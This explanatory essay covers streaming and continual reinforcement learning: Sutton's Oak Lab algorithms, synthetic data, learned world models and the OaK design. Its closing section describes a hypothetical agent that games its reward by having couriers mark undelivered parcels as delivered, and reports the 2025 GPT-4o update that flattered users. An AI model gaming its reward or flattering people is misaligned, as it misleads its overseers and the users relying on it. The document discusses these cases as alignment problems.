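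RMSProp is less safe because it divides by an average of recent gradients instead of a maximum. After a long period of small gradients, which a continual learner will go through many times, the average is tiny, and one large error can then move a weight by up to 32 times the step size at common settings.

### How close streaming comes to replay

The revised tests are much broader. The table shows median scores on the same scale from 0 to 1.

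| Method | 58 Atari games | 50 control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older streaming algorithm without the new techniques | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| New streaming algorithm | 0.975 | 0.519 |
| Standard algorithms with stored data | 0.662 | 1.0 |

The tests favoured the older streaming algorithms, because the researchers gave them the best of 30 settings for each task and gave each new algorithm a single group of settings. For control, they compared against the better of SAC and PPO on each task, which favours methods that store data. The gap is still large, at a median of 0.519 against 1.0, and a robot's work looks more like the control tasks than like Atari.

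The Atari result is also less impressive than it looks, because DQN is eleven years old and later algorithms with replay buffers score far higher. Each agent played for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed, whereas a person learns most of these games in an afternoon.

Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call streaming agents "notoriously sample-inefficient", because an agent that uses each moment once has little chance to learn good features from it. They also train the agent to predict its own internal features a little way ahead. Consecutive moments are so alike that this made training unstable until the researchers altered the updates to stop them from repeating the same direction. The agent then did better than earlier streaming methods on Atari and two sets of simpler games, while training on a few ordinary processor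 cores. Predicting features helps the agent learn more from each moment without storing it, which fits Oak Lab's approach. But Nilaksh and colleagues set out to close a performance gap that they attribute to the missing replay buffer, so they don't share the view that streaming had already caught up.

Stored data can be a handicap when the world changes. In another 2026 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues trained a simulated ant on a floor that switched between high and very low friction every 2 million steps. After a switch, SAC's buffer was full of experience from the previous floor. They tried buffer sizes from one moment to a million, with 60 runs of each. Some smaller buffers helped, but none matched the streaming agent, which recovered after each switch and kept improving each time a floor returned. This suggests that the agent kept something useful from earlier visits, although the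 experiment didn't distinguish remembering the old gait from quickly relearning it.

Doing without a buffer saves a great deal of memory. The same researchers used a circuit board about the size of a thumb drive to run both Pong and a network that learned the game from the screen. The network has 4,539 weights. Between steps, the board stores each weight, its trace and its largest recent update, plus some statistics about the inputs, about 70 kilobytes in total. Storing a million of the game's small frames would take 1 gigabyte, about 14,000 times as much.

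### Adding learned step sizes and memory

These algorithms stop weights from moving too far at once, but they don't learn which weights should move slowly, which was Sutton's main remedy for forgetting. SwiftTD, which Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton published in 2024, does both for linear networks. It learns a step size for each weight from TD errors and caps the share of the error that one update can remove.

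In a linear network, that share is the sum of each step size times its input squared. The courier's network in the step-size example had learned step sizes of 0.41 and 0.55 by the end of its third trip. On a wet trip both inputs are 1, so an update would remove 96% of the error. With a cap of 10%, SwiftTD would scale the step sizes down to 0.043 and 0.057 for that update. The rain weight would still change more than the other weight because its learned step size is larger, but one unusual trip could no longer change either weight by much.

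*Swift-Sarsa* (2025) extends the method from making predictions to choosing actions. Every step size starts at one ten-millionth and can grow to at most 0.1, so a weight barely changes until its step size grows. The method is still linear. According to Elsayed and colleagues, Javed's group adapted it to deep networks by applying SwiftTD to the last layer and ordinary TD learning with traces to the others.

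Oak Lab's two ideas have therefore succeeded separately. Streaming works in deep networks that don't learn a step size for each weight, while the algorithm that learns those step sizes has done so only in a linear layer.

An agent that discards its data also needs to remember what it saw a minute ago. A recurrent network does this by feeding some of its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next moment. If the courier passes a "bridge shut" sign, a unit can stay active until the courier reaches the turning. Engineers usually train such networks by storing a stretch of recent moments and running backpropagation through all of them, which a streaming learner can't do.

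Real-time recurrent learning, from 1989, doesn't need a stored stretch of the stream because it tracks how every weight has affected every unit so far. A network of 1,000 fully connected units has about a million weights, so the program has to keep a billion such numbers and do around a trillion calculations at every step. In 2023 Javed, Sutton and two colleagues found two ways to make the computation grow only in proportion to the number of weights. One was to divide the network into separate columns. Each weight then affects only its own column, so there is far less to track, but one column can't use what another remembers. The other was to train the network in stages.

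Elsayed and colleagues call real-time recurrent learning a promising addition to their algorithms. For Atari, they instead give the agent the last four frames together.

### Choosing the change instead of the step

Sutton's most recent work on streaming comes at step sizes from the other end. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, first decide how much a prediction should change and then work out the step size that will produce that change. To remove half of the error, for instance, the program sets

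step size = 0.5 / (sum of the squared gradients).

For the wet 3 km trip, the squared inputs add up to 10 and the step size is 0.05. For the 10 km trip, they add up to 101 and the step size is about 0.005. In both cases, a 3-minute error shrinks to 1.5 minutes, so the longer trip doesn't cause a larger correction. In a deep network, the formula is only approximate, because gradients change as the weights do.

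When the agent is learning how to act, it has no correct answer to move towards, so the program instead controls how much more or less likely the chosen action becomes, in proportion to how much better or worse than expected it turned out. Sharifnassab and colleagues report that this performs as well as algorithms with batches and replay buffers in many of their tests. They also warn that, because the step size depends on which action the agent happened to take, the updates can on average favour some actions for the wrong reason, though this did not hinder learning in their experiments.

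This method shares one number across the network and rescales each weight's update much as RMSProp does. It makes learning from a stream more reliable, but like the 2024 algorithms, it does not identify which weights hold old knowledge.

### Robots with a broken leg

Streaming suits robots because a robot has only one body and its motors wear. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, a September 2026 study from Yale, tested whether a trained robot could adapt this way. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, using PPO and many parallel simulations. They then switched to streaming and, after 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, disabled the robot's back left leg, made the floor slippery or moved the targets.

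Streaming raised the robot's success rate by up to 90% over the original network. The four best streaming versions reached peak success rates about 60% higher, on average, than those of batch methods that learn from fresh experience. That comparison doesn't include any decline after the peak. Performance did decline over time when robot arms had to handle objects, and in the more complex tasks the robots recovered only partly.

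Javed told Huang that nobody could take an existing model and start updating it with Oak Lab's algorithms. The Yale robot is a partial counterexample. Its network came from ordinary batch training, and most of the streaming versions used it without special preparation. But the network is tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers measured only how well the robot adapted, not how much it forgot. If its leg had been repaired, it might have walked worse than before.

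Learning from scratch on a real robot is harder. According to the Yale researchers, Vasan and colleagues managed it in 2024 for an arm reaching towards targets and a Roomba navigating, but walking and handling objects would take too long to learn from nothing this way. The 2026 revision by Elsayed and colleagues includes a physical four-legged robot that learns to keep to a given heading, partly by sight. Its camera images go through a visual network that other researchers trained in advance and whose weights stay frozen. Streaming changes only the layers after it, which have roughly half a million weights. This combination of a frozen model and a small part that keeps learning is close to what the startup Engram proposes for language models.

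Robots also break. In the July 2026 interview that 金 published, Sutton said that engineers build today's robots to follow instructions precisely, not to experiment. His non-profit Openmind is working with a company in Beijing on a "robot kindergarten", where sturdier machines could learn by trial and error for months instead of days. Until such machines exist, most tests of lifelong learning in robots will have to run in simulation, which Sutton distrusts.

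### A trillion weights on 20 watts

Oak Lab's long-term aim is to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a bright LED bulb. When Lin called this ambitious, Javed replied, "with current technology, I would say it's also impossible". He said that just storing a trillion weights would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

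Sutton backed this up with arithmetic. If computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they double 6.7 times in ten years, a factor of about 100. An agent that needs 20 watts in 2036 should therefore need 2,000 now. Sutton equated "five to ten years" with two orders of magnitude, but five years give only a factor of ten, so the same agent would still need 200 watts in 2031. Javed thought the right algorithm could already do better than 2,000 watts, but neither man cited a measurement.

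Chips have not been improving that fast in the ways that matter most here. Nvidia's published figures for two data-centre chips, the V100 (2017) and the B200 (2024), allow a rough comparison.

| Measure, per watt | V100 | B200 | Time to double | Gain in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 0.42 trillion | 2.25 trillion | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
| Calculations per second at the lowest precision suited to AI | 0.42 trillion (16-bit) | 9 trillion (4-bit) | 1.6 years | About 80-fold |
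| Data read from memory per second | 3 gigabytes | 8 gigabytes | 5 years | 4-fold |

Sutton's rate is about right if the chips may use shorter and shorter numbers. But numbers can't get much shorter, since a 4-bit number already has only 16 possible values. Short numbers also work poorly for streaming learning, in which most weights should change by tiny amounts. If a weight can take only 16 values, a small update will usually round to no change.

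Memory is the harder problem, because a conventional computer has to bring each weight to the processor, change it and send it back. The power this takes is

watts = weights × bits moved per weight × energy per bit × updates per second.

These estimates assume that the agent updates itself five times a second and that moving one bit takes 4 trillionths of a joule, which is about as good as present memory gets. A frozen model with 8-bit weights, run at the same pace, reads each weight once per step. A streaming learner like the one that played Pong reads and writes three numbers per weight, and Swift-Sarsa reads and writes nine. At 16 bits per number, the totals are as follows.

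| Design with a trillion weights | Bits moved per weight | Power for moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 8 | 160 watts |
| Streaming, three numbers per weight | 96 | 1,920 watts |
| Streaming with learned step sizes, nine numbers per weight | 288 | 5,760 watts |
| Streaming, three numbers per weight, with 1% of the weights active at a time | 96 for each active weight | 19 watts |

So Sutton's 2,000 watts is a reasonable guess for a simple streaming learner, at least for moving the data. His remedy for forgetting would nearly triple that. The arithmetic for the updates, at about ten calculations per weight, would take only around 22 watts at a B200's efficiency.

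Keeping the numbers in memory takes additional power. If idle memory draws 20 milliwatts per gigabyte, a trillion 8-bit weights need 20 watts, which matches Javed's remark. Storing three 16-bit numbers per weight would take 120 watts, and storing nine would take 360. Flash memory, which phones use for storage, holds data without power, but it wears out. A cell that can survive 100,000 writes would last less than six hours at five writes a second.

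In July, Sutton described a different way to save power. He told 金 and other reporters that conventional computers are inefficient because they keep moving data between storage and processors, and that a parallel design could leave the data where it is. He cited the brain as evidence that this can work, putting its power at about 60 watts, although the usual estimate is about 20. The estimates above support his argument, since moving the data takes almost 90 times as much power as the calculations. But a chip that computes inside its memory would be a new kind of machine, a much bigger change than the usual doublings.

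The last row of the table shows what algorithms could contribute. If only 1% of the weights take part in each update, the rest can stay where they are. Swift-Sarsa's program already skips every weight whose trace is zero. Sparse activity should also reduce forgetting, as Javed and White found in 2019. But the best-tested deep streaming networks start with sparse weights and then update nearly all of them at every step, so researchers would have to make sparse activity work in a deep network that learns from a stream.

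Combining the two changes looks more plausible than relying on either alone. If computing in place cut the energy needed to move each bit to a tenth, and each update used a tenth of the weights, moving the data would again take about 19 watts. The memory would also have to keep its contents with almost no power and survive constant rewriting. Twenty watts is therefore not physically absurd, but if memory kept improving at its recent rate for ten more years, the simple streaming learner would still need about 500 watts.

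The extrapolation in network size is even larger. By the layer sizes that Elsayed and colleagues list, their Atari network has about 180,000 weights, so a trillion is more than five million times as many. Oak Lab doesn't need to wait for new chips to close some of that gap. If power rises in proportion to the number of weights, Sutton's 2,000 watts for a trillion implies that 20 watts should already be enough for ten billion. A network of that size learning from one stream on 20 watts would be the first real evidence for his estimate.

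## Can simulation and synthetic data replace experience?

A learner with a single stream of experience can't learn about snow until it encounters some, but a simulator can produce snow on demand, without risking damage to a real robot. If a company could generate enough experience before release, its frozen model might rarely meet anything new. Huang raised a version of this idea when she asked Sutton about synthetic data, which the large labs generate because human text is limited. He called it "just a big mistake" and gave the big world hypothesis as his reason.

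### What follows from a big world

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Javed and Sutton argued that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can neither perceive everything that matters nor store the best action for every situation. Amii (2023) also limited the hypothesis to "many problems" in its notice of a talk by Javed, but Sutton applied it to every agent in the Sequoia Capital interview. Some jobs are small enough that a program can easily store the best action for every situation. Noughts and crosses, for example, has only 5,478 positions.

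Javed's argument about two equally complex AI systems is meant to show that the whole world, at least, is always too big. If each system has a trillion numbers in memory, storing a full copy of the other would leave no room for anything else. Two copies of one frozen model are an exception. They can predict each other perfectly when they get the same input, because each only has to run itself. But once the copies have learned from different experience, each would also have to store whatever the other had learned.

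So no agent can be at its best everywhere. Sutton and Javed also need to show that an agent's weights have to change while it runs, but the hypothesis doesn't establish that. Suppose a courier makes 100 trips in the north of a city, where every trip takes 10 minutes, then 100 in the south, where every trip takes 20, and keeps alternating. The simplest network for predicting trip times has one weight, which is its prediction for every trip.

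| Predictor | Average error per trip |
|---|---|
| Best fixed weight (15 minutes) | 5 minutes |
| One weight that keeps learning, with a step size of 0.5 | 0.2 minutes |
| Fixed rule: predict the same time as the last trip | 0.1 minutes |
| Fixed network with an extra input for the district | 0 |

The weight that keeps learning does 25 times better than the best fixed one, even though the city never changes. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver made this argument in 2007, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*. But the rule in the third row does better still without changing any weights. It only requires remembering the last trip, which a frozen language model can do with its context. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that get no further training before a new task, argues more generally that memory can in principle make up for what an agent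 can't currently observe.

A real city contains far more than any context can hold, and weights store knowledge more compactly. That is a good reason to change the weights, but whether to do so is then a question of efficiency, which the size of the world doesn't settle.

### A proof that an agent should never stop

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to formalise the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their agent is part of the computation that makes up its world, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. The agent's capacity is limited by the finite part of the grid it occupies, so there are always behaviours it can't produce, however large it is.

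They then define a goal called interactivity:

interactivity = complexity of future behaviour − complexity of future behaviour given the past,

where complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce the behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so in practice the researchers compare prediction errors:

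interactivity ≈ squared errors if learning stops now − squared errors if learning continues.

When the courier moves from north to south, a frozen prediction of 10 minutes is wrong by 10 minutes on each of the next three trips, and the squared errors add up to 300. A prediction that keeps learning with a step size of 0.5 has errors of 10, 5 and 2.5, and their squares add up to about 131. The interactivity is the difference between the two sums, about 169.

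Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an agent with this goal stops learning, it does worse than it could. That follows almost directly from the definition, since an agent that has stopped learning makes the same errors in both terms and scores zero. The proof doesn't cover agents with other goals, such as delivering a firm's parcels on time. The researchers describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative. Their general framework also puts everything the agent stores into one internal state, which could include a context as well as weights.

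Their experiment is more relevant to plasticity. An agent that could observe only its own actions had to keep choosing actions that a learning predictor could predict but a frozen one could not. A deep network with ordinary units soon failed at this, while a deep linear network kept succeeding and did better with more layers. So even an agent whose objective is to keep learning may be unable to, for reasons like those in the *Nature* experiments.

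### Is the simulated world too small, or just wrong?

Sutton's first objection to synthetic data is that "a little program" will generate it, so the world it describes will be small. Taken literally, this is mistaken. The rules of the Game of Life fit into two sentences, yet the game can run any computer program. The rules of Go are also short, and Huang and Lin put the number of legal positions at about 10^170. Sutton told 金 in July that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown the great potential of learning from simulated experience.

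Simulation worked well for Go because a program can reproduce the game exactly. The stronger half of Sutton's objection is that a simulation of a city is only partly like the city. Suppose engineers write a program that generates trips at four minutes per kilometre plus eight minutes for rain. A million of these trips will teach the delivery network those two numbers accurately. If real couriers also slow down in the wind, the network won't learn that from another million. Sutton's own examples of what simulations miss were friction, the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking.

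Huang replied that there can be infinitely many synthetic worlds, which is a better answer than Sutton and Javed allowed. The engineers could generate some worlds in which wind has no effect and others in which it adds as much as ten minutes to a trip. A model trained on all of them can learn to estimate the effect from its first few real trips, with no change to its weights. Similarly, in 2019 OpenAI trained a network to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, entirely in simulation, while varying friction, sizes and many other properties. With its weights frozen, the network could then adjust to a real hand, even one in a rubber glove. The hand solved about 60% of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the hardest.

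This method covers a range of unknown quantities, but someone must first think to include each one, such as wind. Supporters of *The Big World Hypothesis* still see a use for simulators. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for better ones for testing continual learners, because existing tests change too abruptly and don't make the agent small enough compared with its world.

### Who decides which data are good?

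Javed objected that synthetic data depends on people. He said anyone can write a program that produces harmful synthetic data, so human experts have to choose the data. He asked who would generate it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation.

Huang suggested using the loss curve, the record of a model's errors during training, to choose which synthetic data to keep. That works when there is real data to measure the errors on. For example, a lab could generate ten batches of synthetic essays, train a small model on each, and automatically keep the batch whose model best predicts essays that people wrote.

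Javed's example was a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. If nobody has recorded such flights, there is nothing to test the synthetic data against, and the company needs experts to work out what the echoes should sound like. Real drones could make noises and listen, but they would need people too, to fit their microphones, define their reward and replace the ones that hit walls. Physicists know a lot about how sound travels, so a rough simulator might save many of those drones, even if learning had to continue in a real room.

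Javed has some support from inside the industry. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI means recursive self-improvement), the Chinese journalist 张 reports a discussion between Patel and three AI researchers. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, said post-training teams need many people because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Learning from experience doesn't remove that dependence, however, because an assistant that learns from its user's reactions still relies on the user's judgment.

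### Models that learn from other models' text

Much of what the labs call synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Training on a model's output can erase rare events, a problem that has little to do with the size of the world. Suppose 100 real delivery trips include one in snow. A model learns the proportions exactly and generates 100 new trips, and the firm trains the next model only on those. The chance that none of them is in snow is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives snow a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained the same way.

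Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and the output of later models grows less varied. But The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of* also reports the reply by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that collapse happens when synthetic data replaces human data but not when it is added to the human data. If the firm in the example keeps its original 100 trips, the snow trip stays in the training data.

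Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed linear networks mathematically. When each generation's data replaces the last, the error from noise in the data grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as for the model trained on real data. When each generation's data is added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, however many generations there are.

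So a careful company can avoid collapse. But in this result the synthetic data never reduces the error below its starting level, because no new information comes in from outside. Generated text helps most when something else adds information, such as a stronger model, a document search or a check on the answers.

AI labs already train models on large amounts of synthetic data. According to The Next Web, Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens of 50 types, and Nvidia has released about 10 trillion for pretraining. The research group Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expects the labs to have used it up between 2026 and 2032. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who co-wrote the study of plasticity in eight languages, told Patel that synthetic examples of reasoning now take a model about 80% of the way to its final form,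 before reinforcement learning does the rest, as 张 reports. Synthetic data is hard to call a big mistake when it contributes that much to present models. Sutton's claim therefore has to be that it will stop working, at a time the big world hypothesis doesn't specify.

### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, a proof checker can judge synthetic data. If a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and Lean accepts five, the lab can train on those five correct synthetic proofs without asking a mathematician to read them. The model then attempts harder problems. This also avoids collapse, because the checker adds information the model didn't have about whether each attempt is correct.

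*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example of learning from experience. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Sutton counts these attempts as experience because the program acted and found out what happened, so he doesn't object to all generated data.

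At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of more than 600 contestants solved. It had practised mainly on problems that a language model had translated into Lean's formal language. During the contest it also trained on variations of the contest problems, so its weights were changing while it worked. But it took up to three days on a problem, and people had translated the contest problems by hand. The result shows that the supply of human proofs need not limit a model when a program can check its work.

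Sutton excluded mathematics from his complaint, telling Huang and Lin that its rules are known in advance. But Lean can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, the third researcher in Patel's discussion, distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. Many jobs, such as writing software, fall in between, because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether a customer will like the result.

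### Cars trained in simulation

Huang's best example was driving. She said many of the newest self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulation, find where it differed from reality and fix the differences. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen on the road.

A program can learn a lot about driving in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained simulated cars entirely by having them drive among copies of themselves, for 1.6 billion kilometres. Without any recordings of human drivers to learn from, the cars beat specialised programs on three standard benchmarks, though those benchmarks are also simulations.

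By early 2026 the software in Waymo's driverless taxis had driven billions of miles in simulation and almost 200 million on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Yet in December 2025 Waymo had to recall the software because the taxis had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases, some of them after Waymo's first attempt at a fix.

That is the loop Javed described, in which people notice a failure and then correct the system. A company might want to keep the loop because a single correction reaches every taxi. A taxi that learned for itself would need experience of school buses, and driving past one illegally would give it no useful feedback unless a person or another program flagged it as wrong. The example supports Sutton's prediction that surprises will happen, but not the idea of leaving each car to learn from them alone.

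### Silver's answer: put other agents in the simulation

Silver agrees with Sutton that AI should learn from experience. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system existing human knowledge leaves open how it can learn for itself. But his lab, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to have its agent get that experience in simulation, in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it".

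Silver discussed Sutton's objection in his own Training Data episode on 13 October 2026. In the outline in Sequoia Capital's *A Superlearner for the Age of Experience* (2026), the heading for the part about Go, "one agent is boring, two is infinite", suggests one reply. An agent in a simulator with fixed contents eventually runs out of things to learn. If the simulator contains other agents that are also learning, each improvement by one gives the others a new problem. Sutton says the real world is big because it contains other agents, and by the same reasoning, other agents can make a simulated world big.

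This is a good answer to the complaint that simulations are small. AlphaGo Zero, which overtook the original AlphaGo in under two days, is evidence for it. But more agents don't make the simulation more accurate. Huang and Lin imagine Silver's agent working out the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulated world, it could discover only the laws its builders put in and those that follow from them. Mathematical discoveries should carry over, because mathematics is the same in every world, but a new medicine would still need tests on real cells.

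Silver and Sutton jointly acknowledged in 2025 that AlphaGo's generation of reinforcement learning agents had not managed to move from simulations, where rewards are precise, to the real world, where they are vague. Millidge thinks this gap could still be a problem in 2036, when systems might excel on every benchmark but have little effect on the physical world. Silver is much more confident. He expects strong evidence for his approach within a year and superintelligence within three.

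### A simulator the agent can correct

Javed also told Huang that agents should learn from simulators, but only "simulators they make themselves". Such an agent learns a model of what its actions lead to, uses it to practise or plan, and corrects it whenever the actual results differ from the model's predictions.

Suppose a courier agent's model lists the bridge route at 10 minutes and the tunnel route at 14. One morning the bridge is shut, and the trip takes 25 minutes because of the detour. The agent changes the bridge route's time to 25 without needing an engineer to notice the closure, and its next plan uses the tunnel.

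But the agent now avoids the bridge, so it never collects the data that would show that the bridge has reopened. Sutton ran into this problem in his early work on Dyna. He added a bonus for anything the agent hasn't tried recently:

bonus = κ × √(time since the last try).

If κ is 2 and time is in days, the bonus passes the 11-minute difference between the routes after 31 days, and the agent tries the bridge again. Retrying works well for a bridge, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a medicine is still dangerous. An agent can correct its learned model only where it is willing to go, while engineers can put any disaster they can think of into a simulator.

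The big world hypothesis is a problem for learned models too. Sutton told Huang that any simulation of the world is "microscopic", and a model that has to fit inside the agent will usually be even smaller than a simulator that fills a data centre. The learned model's advantage is that it can represent just the part of the world the agent is in, and change when that part changes.

Companies can get some of this advantage without giving every agent its own model. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a neural network simulator based on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3. It can generate scenes that Waymo's taxis have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. Unlike the little handwritten program Sutton had in mind, such a simulator learns from recordings of the world, and a company can retrain it when the world changes. But retraining happens less often than an agent could correct its own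 model, and it gives every agent the same result, so that part of Javed's case still stands.

### Learning a model and planning with it

Dyna learned a model and planned with it in 1990, and much larger systems have done so since, contrary to Sutton's claim that no system has.

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is the clearest. Nobody gave it the rules of Go, chess or shogi. It learned to turn a position into a list of numbers, predict how those numbers would change after a move, and estimate from them who was winning. Before each move it explored 800 imagined continuations with this model. It played as well as AlphaZero, which did have the rules, and it set records on Atari games. (A real copy of each game still enforced the rules during practice.)

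DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2023), learns a model that predicts what will happen in a game, then improves its policy by practising on short imagined sequences, without searching before every move. With the same settings, it learned over 150 tasks, including how to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues put an earlier version on a real four-legged robot, which learned to roll off its back, stand and walk in an hour. When they began pushing the robot, it learned to cope within ten minutes. The system kept a replay buffer, so it wouldn't meet Oak Lab's rules, but it learned, used and corrected its model in the real world.

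Javed's narrower claim, about abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself, is harder to refute. He said models that predict the next second or millisecond are the wrong kind. MuZero and Dreamer discover their own way of describing a situation, which is one sort of abstraction, but their models still advance one action at a time.

This seriously limits long plans. If the courier's agent makes five decisions a second, a 26-minute trip takes 7,800 decisions. Even if each one-step prediction is 99.9% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.04%. If the agent instead plans in three large steps, such as "get to the bridge", the chance is about 86% even when each prediction is only 95% reliable.

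| System | What one step of its model covers | Who chose the larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna | One action | None |
| MuZero | One move | None |
| DreamerV3 | One action | None |
| Director | One action, with a new goal every eight | The agent chooses the goals; people fixed the interval |
| Sutton's two-room experiment | A whole journey to a doorway | People chose the doorway |

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner et al., 2022) describes the agent that comes closest to a counterexample, Director. One part of Director sets goals that it has discovered for itself, and another learns to reach them. Both parts train inside a learned model, but the model still simulates every small action. Javed's narrower claim is roughly right, at least for large steps that the agent has discovered and can predict as single steps.

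### How OaK is supposed to work

Sutton's design for filling this gap is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. He presented it at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, as the Chinese journalist 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton: AI should evolve by itself, like a baby"), reports. He complained there that the industry treats world models as low-level physics simulators. A model should be able to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" The agent has to find the concepts for such a model while it runs, in a repeating cycle:

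1. It makes new features out of the ones it has, such as one that is active at the river crossing.
2. It picks the features that seem useful and sets itself a subproblem for each, which is to make that feature active.
3. It learns an option for each subproblem. An option is a way of acting plus a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of each option: where it leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
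5. It plans with those models, in steps as long as the options.
6. It keeps the features whose options and models helped, drops the others and builds new features from what is left.

The subproblems must account for the agent's real goal. Suppose one road reaches the crossing in 6 minutes but has a toll worth 8 minutes of the courier's time, and another takes 9 minutes and is free. An agent told only to reach the crossing quickly would learn the toll road. Sutton, Machado and colleagues deal with this in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by counting the ordinary rewards and penalties along the way and adding a bonus for the feature at the end. The toll road then counts as 14 minutes and the free road as 9, so the agent learns the free road. In a small simulated two-room world, options learned this way made planning faster than options that ignored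 the reward.

That experiment covers steps 2 to 5, but the researchers supplied the features. Continual backprop does a limited form of step 1, but it scores units by their recent effect on the next layer, and a feature for the river crossing might have little effect there and still be the best one to plan with. Step 6 would have to trace a plan's success back through a model and an option to the feature that started them. Nobody has shown this working in a large network, where every step would have to keep working while the features beneath it changed.

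Step 2 requires a way to choose among thousands of possible subproblems. Sutton bases his idea on babies. He told 金 that a baby sets itself small problems, notices how much it is learning and moves on when it gets bored. An agent could similarly reward itself for its own progress. Sutton admitted at the conference that nobody can implement OaK yet, and said that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

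## What keeps a model that never stops learning correct and safe?

An agent that invents its own concepts and subproblems while it runs could also invent bad ones. Sutton raised this problem in the interview. He said people keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it during post-training and then freezing it. A person's mind keeps changing, he said, but something makes it settle back into a good place "rather than drifting off into crazy land". He said Oak Lab's biggest ambition is a mind that can keep itself coherent.

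Sutton (2001) argued that if designers don't want to be responsible for the correctness of everything an AI knows, the AI has to check its knowledge itself. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI*, he turned this into the principle that a system can maintain only the knowledge it can verify. One of his examples was knowing that the lunchroom is one floor down, which an agent can verify by going down one floor and seeing where it ends up.

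The courier agent can check its travel times in the same way. But if it has read that the bridge opened in 1931, it can't check that by making deliveries.

TD learning also helps keep predictions coherent, because its error measures how far one prediction disagrees with the next. However, learning predictions from other predictions can make the errors grow. Suppose a single weight, w, sets two predictions of the minutes remaining, w at the depot and 2w at the bridge. The first leg takes 10 minutes, and w starts at 10. The TD error is 10 + 20 − 10 = 20, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 12. The next error is 22, and the weight rises to 14.2. Updates on the second leg would pull it back down. But if couriers usually leave the route at the bridge for other jobs, and the agent updates on the first leg more than four times as often as on the second, the weight grows without limit.

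In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this runaway growth the "deadly triad": approximate predictions, learning from one's own predictions, and learning about one way of acting while following another. An OaK agent would have all three. In 2009, Sutton helped devise corrections that prevent the growth in linear networks, but preventing it in deep networks is harder.

### What experience can't correct

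Even an agent that predicts perfectly can behave badly if its goal is badly chosen. Suppose the delivery firm rewards its agent for every parcel that a courier marks as delivered within 30 minutes. The agent discovers that it gets more reward by telling couriers to mark parcels as delivered when they reach the end of the customer's street. It predicts a higher reward and gets one, so it has no prediction error to learn from. A more accurate model of the world would only help it find more tricks like this.

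As a remedy, Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay on learning from experience proposed that the reward itself could change in response to signs that people are worried or unhappy, so that people could correct a bad goal before it did much harm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but argues that no one knows how to make such agents obey or care about people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that programmers have to write reward functions in code, which can't convey an intention as natural language can, and that open-ended learning creates severe problems of its own.

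In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their approval was a poor guide to what was good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

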